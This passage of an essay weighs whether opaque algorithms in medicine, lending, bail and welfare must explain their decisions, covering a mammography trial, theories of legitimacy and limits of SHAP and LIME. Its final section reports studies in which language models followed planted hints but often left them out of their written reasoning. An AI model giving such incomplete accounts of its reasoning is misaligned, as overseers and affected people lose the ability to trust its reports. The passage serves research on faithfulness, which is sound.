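
Still, prescribing a drug differs from relying on an opaque diagnostic model. A doctor who prescribes paracetamol can't explain its chemistry, but she can fully explain her decision, because the patient has a headache and trials show that the drug relieves headaches. With the model, nobody can explain the judgment about the individual patient. London's argument still holds if we think of the model as a kind of test. A doctor can reasonably act on a blood test without knowing how the laboratory does it, provided that she knows how often it is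 wrong, which she can learn from a trial.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Some of the strongest evidence about an opaque medical system comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial at four screening sites in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a process in which a commercial program, Transpara, first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the program had marked as suspicious.

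A mark shows a radiologist where to look, but she can't follow how a neural network turned the pixels into an 8 rather than a 7. She still decided whether to call the woman back for more tests, so the program supported that decision, but the choice between one reader and two was automated.

Hernström and colleagues reported on detection and workload in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. In 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and either before the next one is due or within two years.

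| | With the program | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists who used the program found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. False alarms hardly changed, at 772 women against 765. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was

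$$\frac{338}{338 + 82} = 80.5\% \quad \text{against} \quad \frac{262}{262 + 93} = 73.8\%$$

The result for missed cancers is less impressive than the one for detection. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so the 12 percent drop may be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse, and they did. Screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Perhaps the next screening would have caught many of the extra cancers anyway, and some may never have harmed the woman. Later screening rounds should help show which.

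The trial supports only the combined use of the program and radiologists, because nobody tested the program alone. But a health service needs to know whether that combination works before adopting it, and the researchers found this out without explaining any of the program's scores.

They could do this because patients, doctors and health authorities all wanted to find dangerous cancers early without alarming too many healthy women. They could also count how often they succeeded, because a biopsy settles most suspicions and a missed dangerous cancer usually grows until somebody finds it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, rejects most unexplained exercises of power but gives three reasons why medicine is a special case. Researchers can check a system's advice in trials, patients in a well-run health service have good reason to trust their doctors,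 and the two sides' interests are aligned.

### Does the model have to be opaque?

London's trade-off matters only if we have to choose between accuracy and explanation. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that we often don't have to. When the data consist of meaningful facts about people, such as age, income and past convictions, simple models frequently predict about as well as complex ones.

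One of her examples is a rule that predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everybody else. On data from Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that can draw on more than a hundred items. Anyone who thinks that a defendant's sex shouldn't count against him can see at once that the rule uses it.

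Later work has supported Rudin for this kind of data. She and her colleagues argued in 2024 that when outcomes are noisy, as with crime and lending, many different models tend to perform about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. Matching an opaque model with a simple one is harder for images. Mirai, an opaque network from MIT, predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. In 2024 Rudin's group published a partly interpretable version, AsymMirai, which relies on differences between the left and right breasts and can show a radiologist where they are. Given one woman who will get cancer within a year and one who won't, Mirai assigns the first woman the higher risk about 84 percent of the time, and AsymMirai does so about 79 percent of the time. Over five years, the figures are 71 and 66 percent.

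Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models for critical decisions when developers can build them. They doubt this will often be possible for images, text and long medical records, where an equally good simple model can be hard to find and may not exist.

Rudin's reply is therefore strongest in lending, bail and welfare, where an agency probably gains little from an opaque model and should have to say why it didn't use a simpler one. In mammography, a model that radiologists can partly follow is five points less accurate, which may be too much to give up, especially if a trial has already shown that the opaque model works.

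### Power, procedure and authority

Suppose a city uses an opaque model to allocate social housing, and a careful study finds that the homes have gone to the families who needed them most. Lazar would say this settles only *what* the city did with its power. Residents can still ask *how* it made its decisions and *who* gave it, or the company that built the model, the right to make them.

In Lazar's terms, the study supplies a "mere justification", because it shows why the allocation was permissible but not how it came about. If the city could show both, it would have a "justifying explanation". Lazar doesn't think we should demand justifying explanations in general, because people also need explanations of decisions that turn out to be unjustified, and perhaps need those most.

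Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Those who govern use this power to settle, carry out and enforce an institution's norms.

1. When some people have power over others, this threatens individual liberty, equal standing and collective self-determination, even if they use it well. If the stakes are high, they should therefore exercise it by proper procedures and with proper authority.
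2. Proper procedure involves limits set in advance, publicly known rules, and a way to hold officials to account afterwards. Nobody can hold an official to a limit without being able to find out whether she kept to it.
3. Authority to govern comes from the people governed. Like consent, their authorisation has to be informed and public, and they must be able to withdraw it.
4. It must therefore be possible for reasonably competent members of the community to determine that power is being exercised legitimately and with proper authority. This is the publicity requirement.
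5. They can determine this only if they understand how decisions were made and by whom.
6. So the powerful must be able to explain their decisions to the community.

To support the claim about authority, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, keeping no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The town really did choose her, but she can't prove it. Lazar thinks her order gives you no reason to obey, and that the attempt to give her authority has failed.

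The example supports Lazar's claim about authority well. He also claims that if you can't tell whether you are being treated as an equal, then you are not, which seems too strong. A conscientious official whose records burn in a fire has still treated people fairly, even if nobody can now verify it. It would be enough for Lazar to make the weaker claim that officials have a duty to keep their decisions open to checking, and that a city breaks this duty when it chooses a system that makes checking impossible.

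Lazar wants citizens to be able to learn which rules the system applied, what data its developers trained it on, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result. They should also be able to trace each decision to a person with the authority to make it. He doesn't require a technical account of how the model works, and the city could supply much of this information even for an opaque model. It would have more trouble meeting his demand that decisions rest on the right reasons, because for that he wants developers to identify, "where possible", how much each feature contributed.

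Lazar defends this last demand with the case of someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. Such a person seems less in charge of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good. He thinks a community is in a similar position if it lets a model that nobody understands make its collective decisions.

The city owes these duties mainly to the community. Lazar says that a family that didn't get a home may have no complaint of its own if the refusal was right, but its fellow citizens would still have one about how the city used its power. The city needn't explain every refusal, as long as it could do so on request. Where publishing the details would let people game the system, officials can explain it to elected representatives instead.

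### Planning and self-defence

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, focuses on the people a decision affects. She discusses IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers. Its developers kept the method secret, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

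Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". They need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their conduct to meet them, and challenge mistakes. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of this, because nobody tells him what he is supposed to have done. The interest is weighty in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and in which others have authority over them. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanations on this interest by arguing that explanations protect it better than the alternatives and that decision-makers can provide them without an excessive burden.

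One alternative is to give people evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, took personality tests, and wasn't hired for any of the jobs. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant before they could tell that something might be wrong.

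She asks decision-makers for a "normative explanation", which states the rule and the main reasons for it, and a causal explanation of what people can do to get the result they want. Most other writers would call the first a justification. For a loan, the causal explanation describes what generally makes people more likely to repay, not how the model produced this applicant's score.

A bank could provide much of this without opening up its model. But it must also describe, at least roughly, how the model relates inputs to outputs. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies on post-hoc methods, which she considers inexpensive and available. Babic and colleagues distrust these methods, and Vredenburgh also discusses the worry that a simplified model may give people an illusion of understanding.

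Her solution is to vary the requirement with the stakes. If an institution imposes serious harms, or distributes things to which people are entitled, it may not use a procedure so opaque that they have no opportunity to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits among competitors, a more abstract explanation is enough, as long as it leaves them on an equal footing. She also wants experts whose help is free, like the caseworkers who guide people through a welfare system, because few people have time to study every institution that affects them.

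A trial like MASAI wouldn't answer her objection. Suppose an agency used an opaque method to fine people and could show that it fined only those who deserved it. The people fined might still complain that they couldn't have known in advance what would get them fined. This complaint doesn't arise with mammograms, because a woman who goes for one isn't trying to comply with anything.

Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. They argue that requiring such explanations makes decisions worse when the criteria for a good decision have to be discovered along the way. For instance, a committee choosing a theatre's artistic director may only work out what it is looking for as it meets the candidates. If it could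 use only criteria that it had stated in advance and that outsiders could verify, it might have to ignore the qualities that impressed it most. Cordasco and Véliz accept that decision-makers sometimes owe a full explanation, but they base this duty on legality, fairness and trust.

Their objection applies more to hiring and promotion than to taxes or benefits. A welfare office should not work out its criteria as it goes along, because the law is supposed to have set them already.

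### Judging by outcomes

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, raises a more basic doubt about whether automated systems can supply the explanations people want. She accepts that people have good reasons for wanting them, since an explanation could help them check a decision for fairness, keep some control over their own lives, and notice harm to society. She argues that an explanation can serve these purposes only if it identifies a factor that made a difference to the outcome, at a level of detail that suits the person asking.

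A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she had no long-term loan history. That gives her something to work on, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know what justifies the bank's use of loan history. A long history may be a sign that someone uses credit responsibly, or it may simply correlate with wealth, in which case the bank is helping to entrench inequality.

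Taylor sees three problems with a right to explanation. In complex systems, it isn't clear that anyone can reliably identify the factors that made the difference. Reasons are even harder to identify, because a machine can't have reasons and the company behind it often keeps its own secret. The right would also require banks, hospitals and police forces to reveal far more about themselves than anyone ever asked bank managers to reveal, which makes it harder to defend.

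She therefore proposes to judge automated decisions by their effects. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, that is reason enough to act, however it works internally. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what men think.

The second problem seems less serious than Taylor suggests, since the people who chose to use loan history had reasons, and a government can order a secretive bank to disclose those reasons. However, no law can remove the difficulty of tracing a neural network's output.

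Taylor's proposal suits regulators better than applicants. An applicant cannot learn anything about her own case, or how to improve it, from a table of refusals by income group, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve purposes like fairness and autonomy. The proposal also works only if someone can observe the outcomes. In Lazar's example, a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm rates him as likely to be arrested again, so nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

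Lazar goes too far when he adds that randomised trials are inconceivable here. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether judges saw a pretrial risk score, then followed what happened to the defendants. Such a trial can show whether scores change judges' decisions and whether more defendants miss court or commit crimes. But it can't show whether a particular defendant's detention was right, or how much crime the county must prevent to justify jailing people who haven't been convicted.

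Outcomes can also be a reason to demand an explanation. Vredenburgh points to American discrimination law, under which officials look for suspicious patterns because discrimination is hard to detect in any single case. As a rule of thumb, they take notice when one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the rate of the group selected most often. If a firm's software accepts 60 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 50 percent, and the firm may have to justify its method. The pattern alone doesn't establish whether the method is defensible, but officials can look for it even when the software is opaque.

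### What appeal courts look at

Babic and colleagues think the law already reviews decisions without explaining them. When an American appeals court reviews a trial, it usually accepts the facts as the trial judge found them. It asks whether she made legal errors and whether the reasons in her written opinion are sound. It doesn't try to find out what motivated her. A judge who used to be a prosecutor may be too inclined to believe the police, but the appeals court reviews the opinion she wrote. Different lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same result, and judges may not know their own motives.

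In a footnote, Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe "would be relevant", but call this an extreme exception. Bribery is rare, but it matters to the analogy because a bribed judge can still write an excellent opinion and reach the correct result. If only sound reasons counted, the bribe would be irrelevant.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man whom a village mayor had tried and fined $100 for breaking Prohibition laws. The mayor received $12 for himself if he convicted and nothing if he acquitted. The Court held that the man was entitled to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him, and it did not require proof that the money had swayed the mayor.

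*Bracy v. Gramley* (1997) comes even closer to an inquiry into a judge's actual reasons. A Chicago judge, Thomas Maloney, had sentenced William Bracy to death, and a jury later convicted Maloney of taking bribes in other murder cases. Bracy argued that Maloney had been especially harsh on defendants who didn't pay, to avoid suspicion. The Supreme Court allowed him to look for evidence of this.

Appeal courts don't examine a judge's motives unless there are specific grounds for suspicion. They can do this because so much else is in the open. The judge holds a public office, both sides have heard the evidence, and she has to sign her reasons. Appeal courts also routinely check whether the trial judge had jurisdiction and followed the rules, which are Lazar's *who* and *how* questions.

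When a model is opaque, the written reasons for its decision usually come from a person, who may not know how the model reached its output. If a defendant has grounds for suspicion, the information needed to settle the matter may not exist, so a court could not order anyone to disclose it. Statistical tests can show that a model treats two groups differently, but they may not show what happened in the defendant's case.

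Babic and colleagues have another reason to care about how a decision was actually made. They value justifications partly as a check on power, since officials who have to give reasons expose those reasons to criticism. But they concede that officials can make up false justifications, and someone has to find out what really happened to catch them.

### One standard for people and machines?

People are opaque too, so it may seem unfair to demand more from software. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of opaque algorithms often apply a double standard, because we accept explanations from human officials that leave out most of what went on in their heads. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard under which automated systems should be more transparent than people. *Explanation and agency* (2022) takes a middle position, the "symmetry thesis", which holds that people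 have a right to an explanation whenever a choice they don't understand significantly affects them, whether or not a machine was involved.

Lazar replies that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing what anyone was thinking. A housing officer can say which procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her, and an agency that uses a model can give the same information. This seems a fair basis for a single standard for people and software. Scale may still justify a stricter standard for software, because a flaw in a widely used model affects every office that uses it, not just the families on one prejudiced officer's list. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could shift bail decisions in many parts of the United States by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

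### Which decisions each argument covers

London's argument covers tasks in which people agree on the goal, can measure success, and have no reason to suspect that those in charge have a different goal. Reading scans and forecasting floods are examples. Flood forecasters can soon check their predictions against the river, and they want the same thing as the people downstream. If an opaque system does better than the alternatives at such tasks, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable deaths and bring little benefit.

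The argument doesn't extend to raising a debt against someone, cutting off their benefits or keeping them in jail. In these cases, an agency uses power over people who can't walk away, and it is supposed to follow rules they can know in advance. Even if the model never made a mistake, Lazar's questions about procedure and authority would remain, as would Vredenburgh's about how people can plan and defend themselves. Answering those questions doesn't always require explaining how the model works internally. But a decision isn't acceptable if the agency can't say which rule it applied, however good the statistics are.

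Decisions about loans, jobs and donated organs fall in between, and it often helps to divide them into parts. A transplant service might use an opaque model to predict how long a kidney would last in each patient, then check those predictions against how long the transplanted kidneys last. But no trial can settle how much extra years of kidney function should count against another patient's longer wait, so the service should state the weight openly, defend it, and say who chose it.

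An organisation can also use the same program for a different kind of decision without changing its code. MASAI supports using Transpara's scores to decide how many radiologists look at a mammogram. If a health authority short of money used the scores to decide which women to stop inviting for screening, its officials would be withdrawing a public service. The women would be entitled to ask who had authorised that and by what rule, and they wouldn't find the answer in the trial's figures.

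## Which moral faults can an explanation reveal?

If the two defaults on the refused applicant's file belong to somebody else, a faithful explanation will list them and she can spot the mistake. But the same explanation will not show her whether the bank refuses people from her ethnic group four times as often as others, or whether it could lend just as safely under a less strict rule.

| Fault | What a faithful explanation shows | What else somebody needs |
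|---|---|---|
| False input | The model counted two defaults | Her true payment record |
| Irrelevant factor | Owning a sports car cost a patient her place | Knowledge that cars have no bearing on need |
| Forbidden ground | Her religion raised her score | A standard that rules out religion |
| Missing factor | At most, a list of inputs without it | An idea of what should have counted |
| Discriminatory aim | The criterion, but not why anyone chose it | Emails, minutes and testimony |
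| Unfair pattern | How the model treats one case, or cases in general | Results for everybody, by group |
| Bad purpose | How the score came about | What the organisation does with the score |
| Better alternative | The rule in use | Tests of other rules |

A complete and faithful explanation has to include any false input, irrelevant factor or forbidden ground that contributed to the output. Omitted facts are harder to notice. If an applicant defaulted twice, but only because she was in hospital, the explanation won't mention the hospital because it wasn't among the model's inputs.

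An explanation of a prediction does not reveal whether the prediction is used for a bad purpose. As with the mortality model, a landlord's predictions of which tenants will ask for repairs would have the same explanation whether he used them to send a plumber or to end leases.

### Wrongs that depend on the reason

Robodebt's false debts would have been wrong whatever anyone at the department was thinking, but some wrongs depend on what the decision-maker was thinking. Suppose two firms each turn down a pregnant woman, saying that another candidate was slightly better, and in both cases this is true. The first firm compared the candidates and chose on merit. The manager at the second never compared them, because he doesn't hire pregnant women. Both firms can cite the same normative reason for the same outcome, but only the second firm has discriminated.

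Like the case of the bribed judge, this case poses a difficulty for Babic and colleagues' view that a justification needs only normative reasons, because finding the fault requires asking what actually motivated the manager.

Courts ask the same question in discrimination cases. In Britain, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race or religion, so a court has to find out how the treatment came about. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled on the case of Mr James, who had gone swimming with his wife at a council pool in Eastleigh. The council let people in free once they reached state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Both were 61, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the judges held by three votes to two that it had directly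 discriminated against him, because he would have got in free if he had been a woman.

The law therefore distinguishes the ground of a decision from the motive behind it. Anyone could have found the ground by reading the pool's charging rule, but the rule didn't show whether the council meant well, which the judges considered irrelevant.

Philosophers disagree about whether motives can make an act impermissible. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argues that they usually can't, at least not directly. Someone deciding whether she may do something considers the facts for and against it, such as who will get hurt, rather than her own state of mind. Her motives affect how well she decided and what her act means for her relations with other people. On this view, the sugar tax could be permissible even if the corrupt minister introduced it to enrich her husband, though her reasons would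 still be damning. Scanlon allows that an act's meaning sometimes affects whether it is permissible, and he discusses racial discrimination as an example.

Steven Sverdlik defends the opposing view in *Motive and Rightness* (2011), arguing that a motive can sometimes determine whether an act is right or wrong. The case of the pregnant applicant seems to support him, since it is hard to say what was wrong with her rejection without mentioning the manager's reason for it.

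The dispute could matter more for the remedy than for the review. The reviewer has to know why the manager refused her, whether prejudice makes the refusal itself wrong or gives it an insulting meaning. But if the refusal was impermissible, the firm should perhaps decide again, even though she will probably lose to the better candidate. If the only fault is the manager's attitude, the firm might discipline him and let the decision stand.

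The attitudes behind a scoring model are those of the people who adopted it, since the model itself has none. An explanation of the model can reveal that it uses a criterion like pension age, but not what those people hoped to achieve by using it, because the code would be the same whatever their aim.

### A rule about one postcode

Suppose a bank refuses every applicant from one postcode and accepts everyone else. It has 1,000 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, A and B.

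| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Live in the postcode (refused) | 200 | 800 |
| Live elsewhere (accepted) | 800 | 200 |

The bank refuses 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A. The model has access to each applicant's group but gives it zero weight, so a refused applicant from group B gets a true explanation in which only her address counts. The bank would still have refused her if she had belonged to group A and lived at the same address, and her neighbours from group A received the same letter. To see the pattern, she would need the table of refusal rates by group, and the bank may not record the data needed to compile it.

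Whether group membership gets zero in a SHAP explanation depends on the version of SHAP. The method has to estimate what the model would do if only some of the applicant's features were known. One version fills in the rest from applicants chosen at random, and group membership then contributes nothing. Another version fills them in only from applicants who share the known features. Half of all applicants are refused, but 80 percent of group B are, so learning her group first raises her expected chance of refusal from 0.5 to 0.8. Learning it after her postcode adds nothing. As with Alice and Bob's taxi, SHAP averages over the two orders:

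$$\text{group} = \frac{0.3 + 0}{2} = 0.15 \qquad \text{postcode} = \frac{0.5 + 0.2}{2} = 0.35$$

Both versions are correct. The first describes what the model uses, while the second also reflects what one input indicates about another. But a reader who saw 0.15 beside "group" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model penalises group B directly, and a reader who saw zero could wrongly conclude that the rule has nothing to do with group B.

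As with the American rule of thumb about selection rates, these figures are only a reason to investigate. It would help to know whether the postcode predicts default. If 10 percent of borrowers default both in the postcode and elsewhere, the rule shuts out most of group B without benefiting anyone, and it takes little moral theory to condemn it.

Suppose instead that 20 percent would default in the postcode and 10 percent elsewhere. The postcode rule refuses 1,000 people, of whom 200 would have defaulted, and lets through 100 other defaulters. An analyst tests a different rule, which refuses anyone with two recent missed payments. It refuses 300 people from group B and 200 from group A, and 200 of those refused would have defaulted. The bank would suffer the same number of defaults while lending to 500 more people who repay. Given these facts, the postcode rule can be condemned on the fairly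 modest moral premise that a lender shouldn't shut out most of a group when another rule would protect the lender equally well and do much less harm.

Without such an alternative, people will disagree about the postcode rule. Some would accept it because it is accurate. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that we have a duty not to compound earlier injustice. If she is right, it matters why so many of group B live there. If landlords elsewhere used to turn them away, the bank is now disadvantaging them again because of that earlier exclusion. No explanation of the model could include this history, and somebody would still have to decide how to weigh it against the bank's losses.

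It may also matter why the bank chose postcodes. In 1979 the US Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that put military veterans ahead of other candidates for state jobs, when more than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who had lost jobs to veterans with lower exam scores, argued that this was unconstitutional sex discrimination. The Court upheld the law because it found that legislators had adopted it in spite of its effect on women, not because of it. By that test, if two banks had the same rule and the same figures, one could be found to have discriminated and the other not, depending on their reasons for adopting the rule. In British law, a claimant can instead allege indirect discrimination, which doesn't require proof of a bad motive. The bank would have to show that its rule was a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim.

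A pattern in decisions can also be evidence of the reasons behind them. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue for organs in which 50 White patients, who are older and in poor health, are placed ahead of 50 Black patients, who are young and in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this order could be justified, except perhaps by the coin flip mentioned earlier. But a fair draw would put all the White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so anyone who saw this queue should doubt that it came from one. The patients' health is a much more likely explanation. It may also be a better justification than Babic and colleagues allow, since the patients at the front are the sickest.

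### When a simple model stands in for a complex one

An explanation can reveal a false input or a forbidden ground only if it is faithful to the model, which is often in doubt when the model is opaque. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate LIME with an applicant who has two recent defaults, a low income and a poor credit history. The simple model that LIME fits around her case gives weights to her defaults, income and age, but none to her credit history. She cannot tell whether credit history made no difference to the opaque model's output, or whether it did and LIME dropped it to keep the explanation short.

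The result also depends on how far LIME's samples range from the applicant's own data. Suppose an opaque model puts the risk at 0.8 for anyone who earns less than 1,200 a month and at 0.4 for everyone else. The applicant earns 900. If LIME samples incomes between 800 and 1,000, the model gives 0.8 every time, so the best-fitting line is flat and income appears not to matter. If it samples 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 and weights them equally, the line shows risk falling by 0.04 for each extra 100 of monthly income.

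Her risk stays the same until she earns 1,200, and then it halves. She might wrongly conclude from the flat line that there is no point in earning more, and from the sloping line that a raise of 100 would help a little. LIME normally reduces this problem by giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original, but somebody still has to decide what counts as close.

### What the theorems rule out

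SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, also compare the applicant with a baseline, such as the average applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that for many questions these methods can be no better than guessing, even though many people consider them more reliable because they use a baseline.

The proof covers every method with two properties. The method is complete if the contributions of all the features add up to the gap between this output and the baseline. It is linear if, in a model whose features don't interact, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own. Both sound desirable, but completeness already causes trouble in a model with one feature. Suppose that incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 2,000 and that

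$$\text{risk} = 1 - \frac{\text{income}}{2{,}000}$$

A contribution of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Suppose the average risk is 0.5. Someone who earns 1,000 also has a risk of 0.5, so her income gets a contribution of zero. Yet if she earned 1,200, her risk would fall to 0.4.

In this case, anyone who could see the formula would understand what had happened. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem is much worse with a flexible class of models, such as neural networks. For any contribution from income and any behaviour near the applicant, such as risk that rises with income or risk that falls, some model in the class has both. So a regulator who sees only the contribution can't rule out either behaviour.

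They state the result in terms of tests. Say the regulator wants to flag models in which a higher income would raise the applicant's risk. The test's sensitivity is its chance of flagging such a model, and its specificity is its chance of clearing one in which a higher income would lower her risk, each taken for the model that the test handles worst. For any test that uses only the contributions,

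$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A test with a sensitivity of 0.7 has a specificity of at most 0.3. The regulator could do as well by ignoring the model and flagging 70 percent of cases at random.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on the models that banks actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and checked the methods against what each network did when they changed an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the network was sensitive to it. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as accurate as random guessing.

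People rely on these numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero contributions that certain entry requirements had no effect on a trial's survival results. It is safer to ask a precise question and run the model many times. To find out whether an extra 300 a month would change the applicant's result, the bank can rerun the model with the extra 300 added.

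### Methods that disagree

An auditor concerned that one explanation method could mislead might try several and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had encountered disagreements between methods. One had seen a loan refusal where, according to one method, a past bankruptcy made refusal more likely, while according to another it made refusal less likely.

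Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. For photographs, LIME and a form of SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, but Integrated Gradients and another method, SmoothGrad, ranked individual pixels in practically unrelated orders.

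Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the answers, practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods has malfunctioned, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. But an applicant who receives a list headed "main reasons for our decision" won't know which of those things was measured. Several methods could also agree on a false account. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that the methods agree more. When a model has been trained this way, agreement between the methods is weaker evidence that they are right about it.

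*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, concerns inputs that are often correlated, such as postcode and income. Training a model twice on such data can produce two equally accurate versions, one relying more on postcode and the other more on income. A faithful ranking of the two inputs would have to reverse between versions, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them. The only way to avoid this conflict is not to rank them. This seems right, and it makes proxies harder to find, because postcode may fall in the ranking after a model is retrained even though the decisions barely change.

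Krishna and colleagues also point to earlier findings that explanations can be made to look better than the model deserves.

### Looking for a fault nobody has thought of

Perhaps an explanation could at least alert people to an irrelevant factor they hadn't suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by deliberately building faulty models. In one experiment, they trained a network to judge children's stage of development from hand X-rays. They added a hospital's tag to all the training images of children who hadn't reached puberty, so the network learned to rely on the tag. They also used stripes and a blurred background as false cues, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

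Methods that highlight parts of an image usually highlighted the tag on a tagged X-ray, so someone who suspected the tag could confirm that the network used it. Someone who didn't suspect it and looked only at ordinary X-rays got little warning that anything was wrong. The blur was hard to detect even for people looking for it. The highlighting methods also raised false alarms by marking the tag when the network didn't use it. In a study with 200 people, those whom the researchers hadn't told about the false cues didn't reliably reject the faulty models.

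*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal hidden cues and concludes, more hopefully, that some methods may succeed. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, and their results may not apply to tables, where a column labelled "sports car" is easier to notice than a blurred background in an image. Still, the methods they tested worked best for people who already suspected the right cue, which is worrying because those people could have tested for it directly.

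### Language models that give their own reasons

A bank that uses a language model to assess applications might ask it for its reasons. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. It reads like a record of how the model reached its decision, and researchers test whether it is one by planting hints in the prompt.

Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, note its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C, or an answer key that somebody supposedly obtained without permission. If the model switches to the suggested option, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

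*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 percent. Both models are now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. In the 10,276 cases where a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning 70 percent of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent and depended little on model size.

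DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its rate nearly doubled to 75 percent, so the rise from 25 to 70 percent should not be read as steady progress. Young's possible explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that the model had changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. The choice of judge matters a great deal, since a different procedure for classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 83 percent.

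How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged hints about the supposed answer key 79 percent of the time, the professor's opinion 54 percent, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer before 36 percent. Their reasoning was therefore least informative about the influence of authority and habit, which a reviewer of official decisions would particularly want to know about.

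Most people see only a model's final answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55 percent of cases, in both in 32 percent, and in neither in 12 percent. GPT-OSS-120B followed a misleading hint 819 times, and none of those answers contained such a word. A word search misses some paraphrases, but paraphrase alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. An applicant who received only the answer would usually get a less complete account than an auditor who could read the reasoning.

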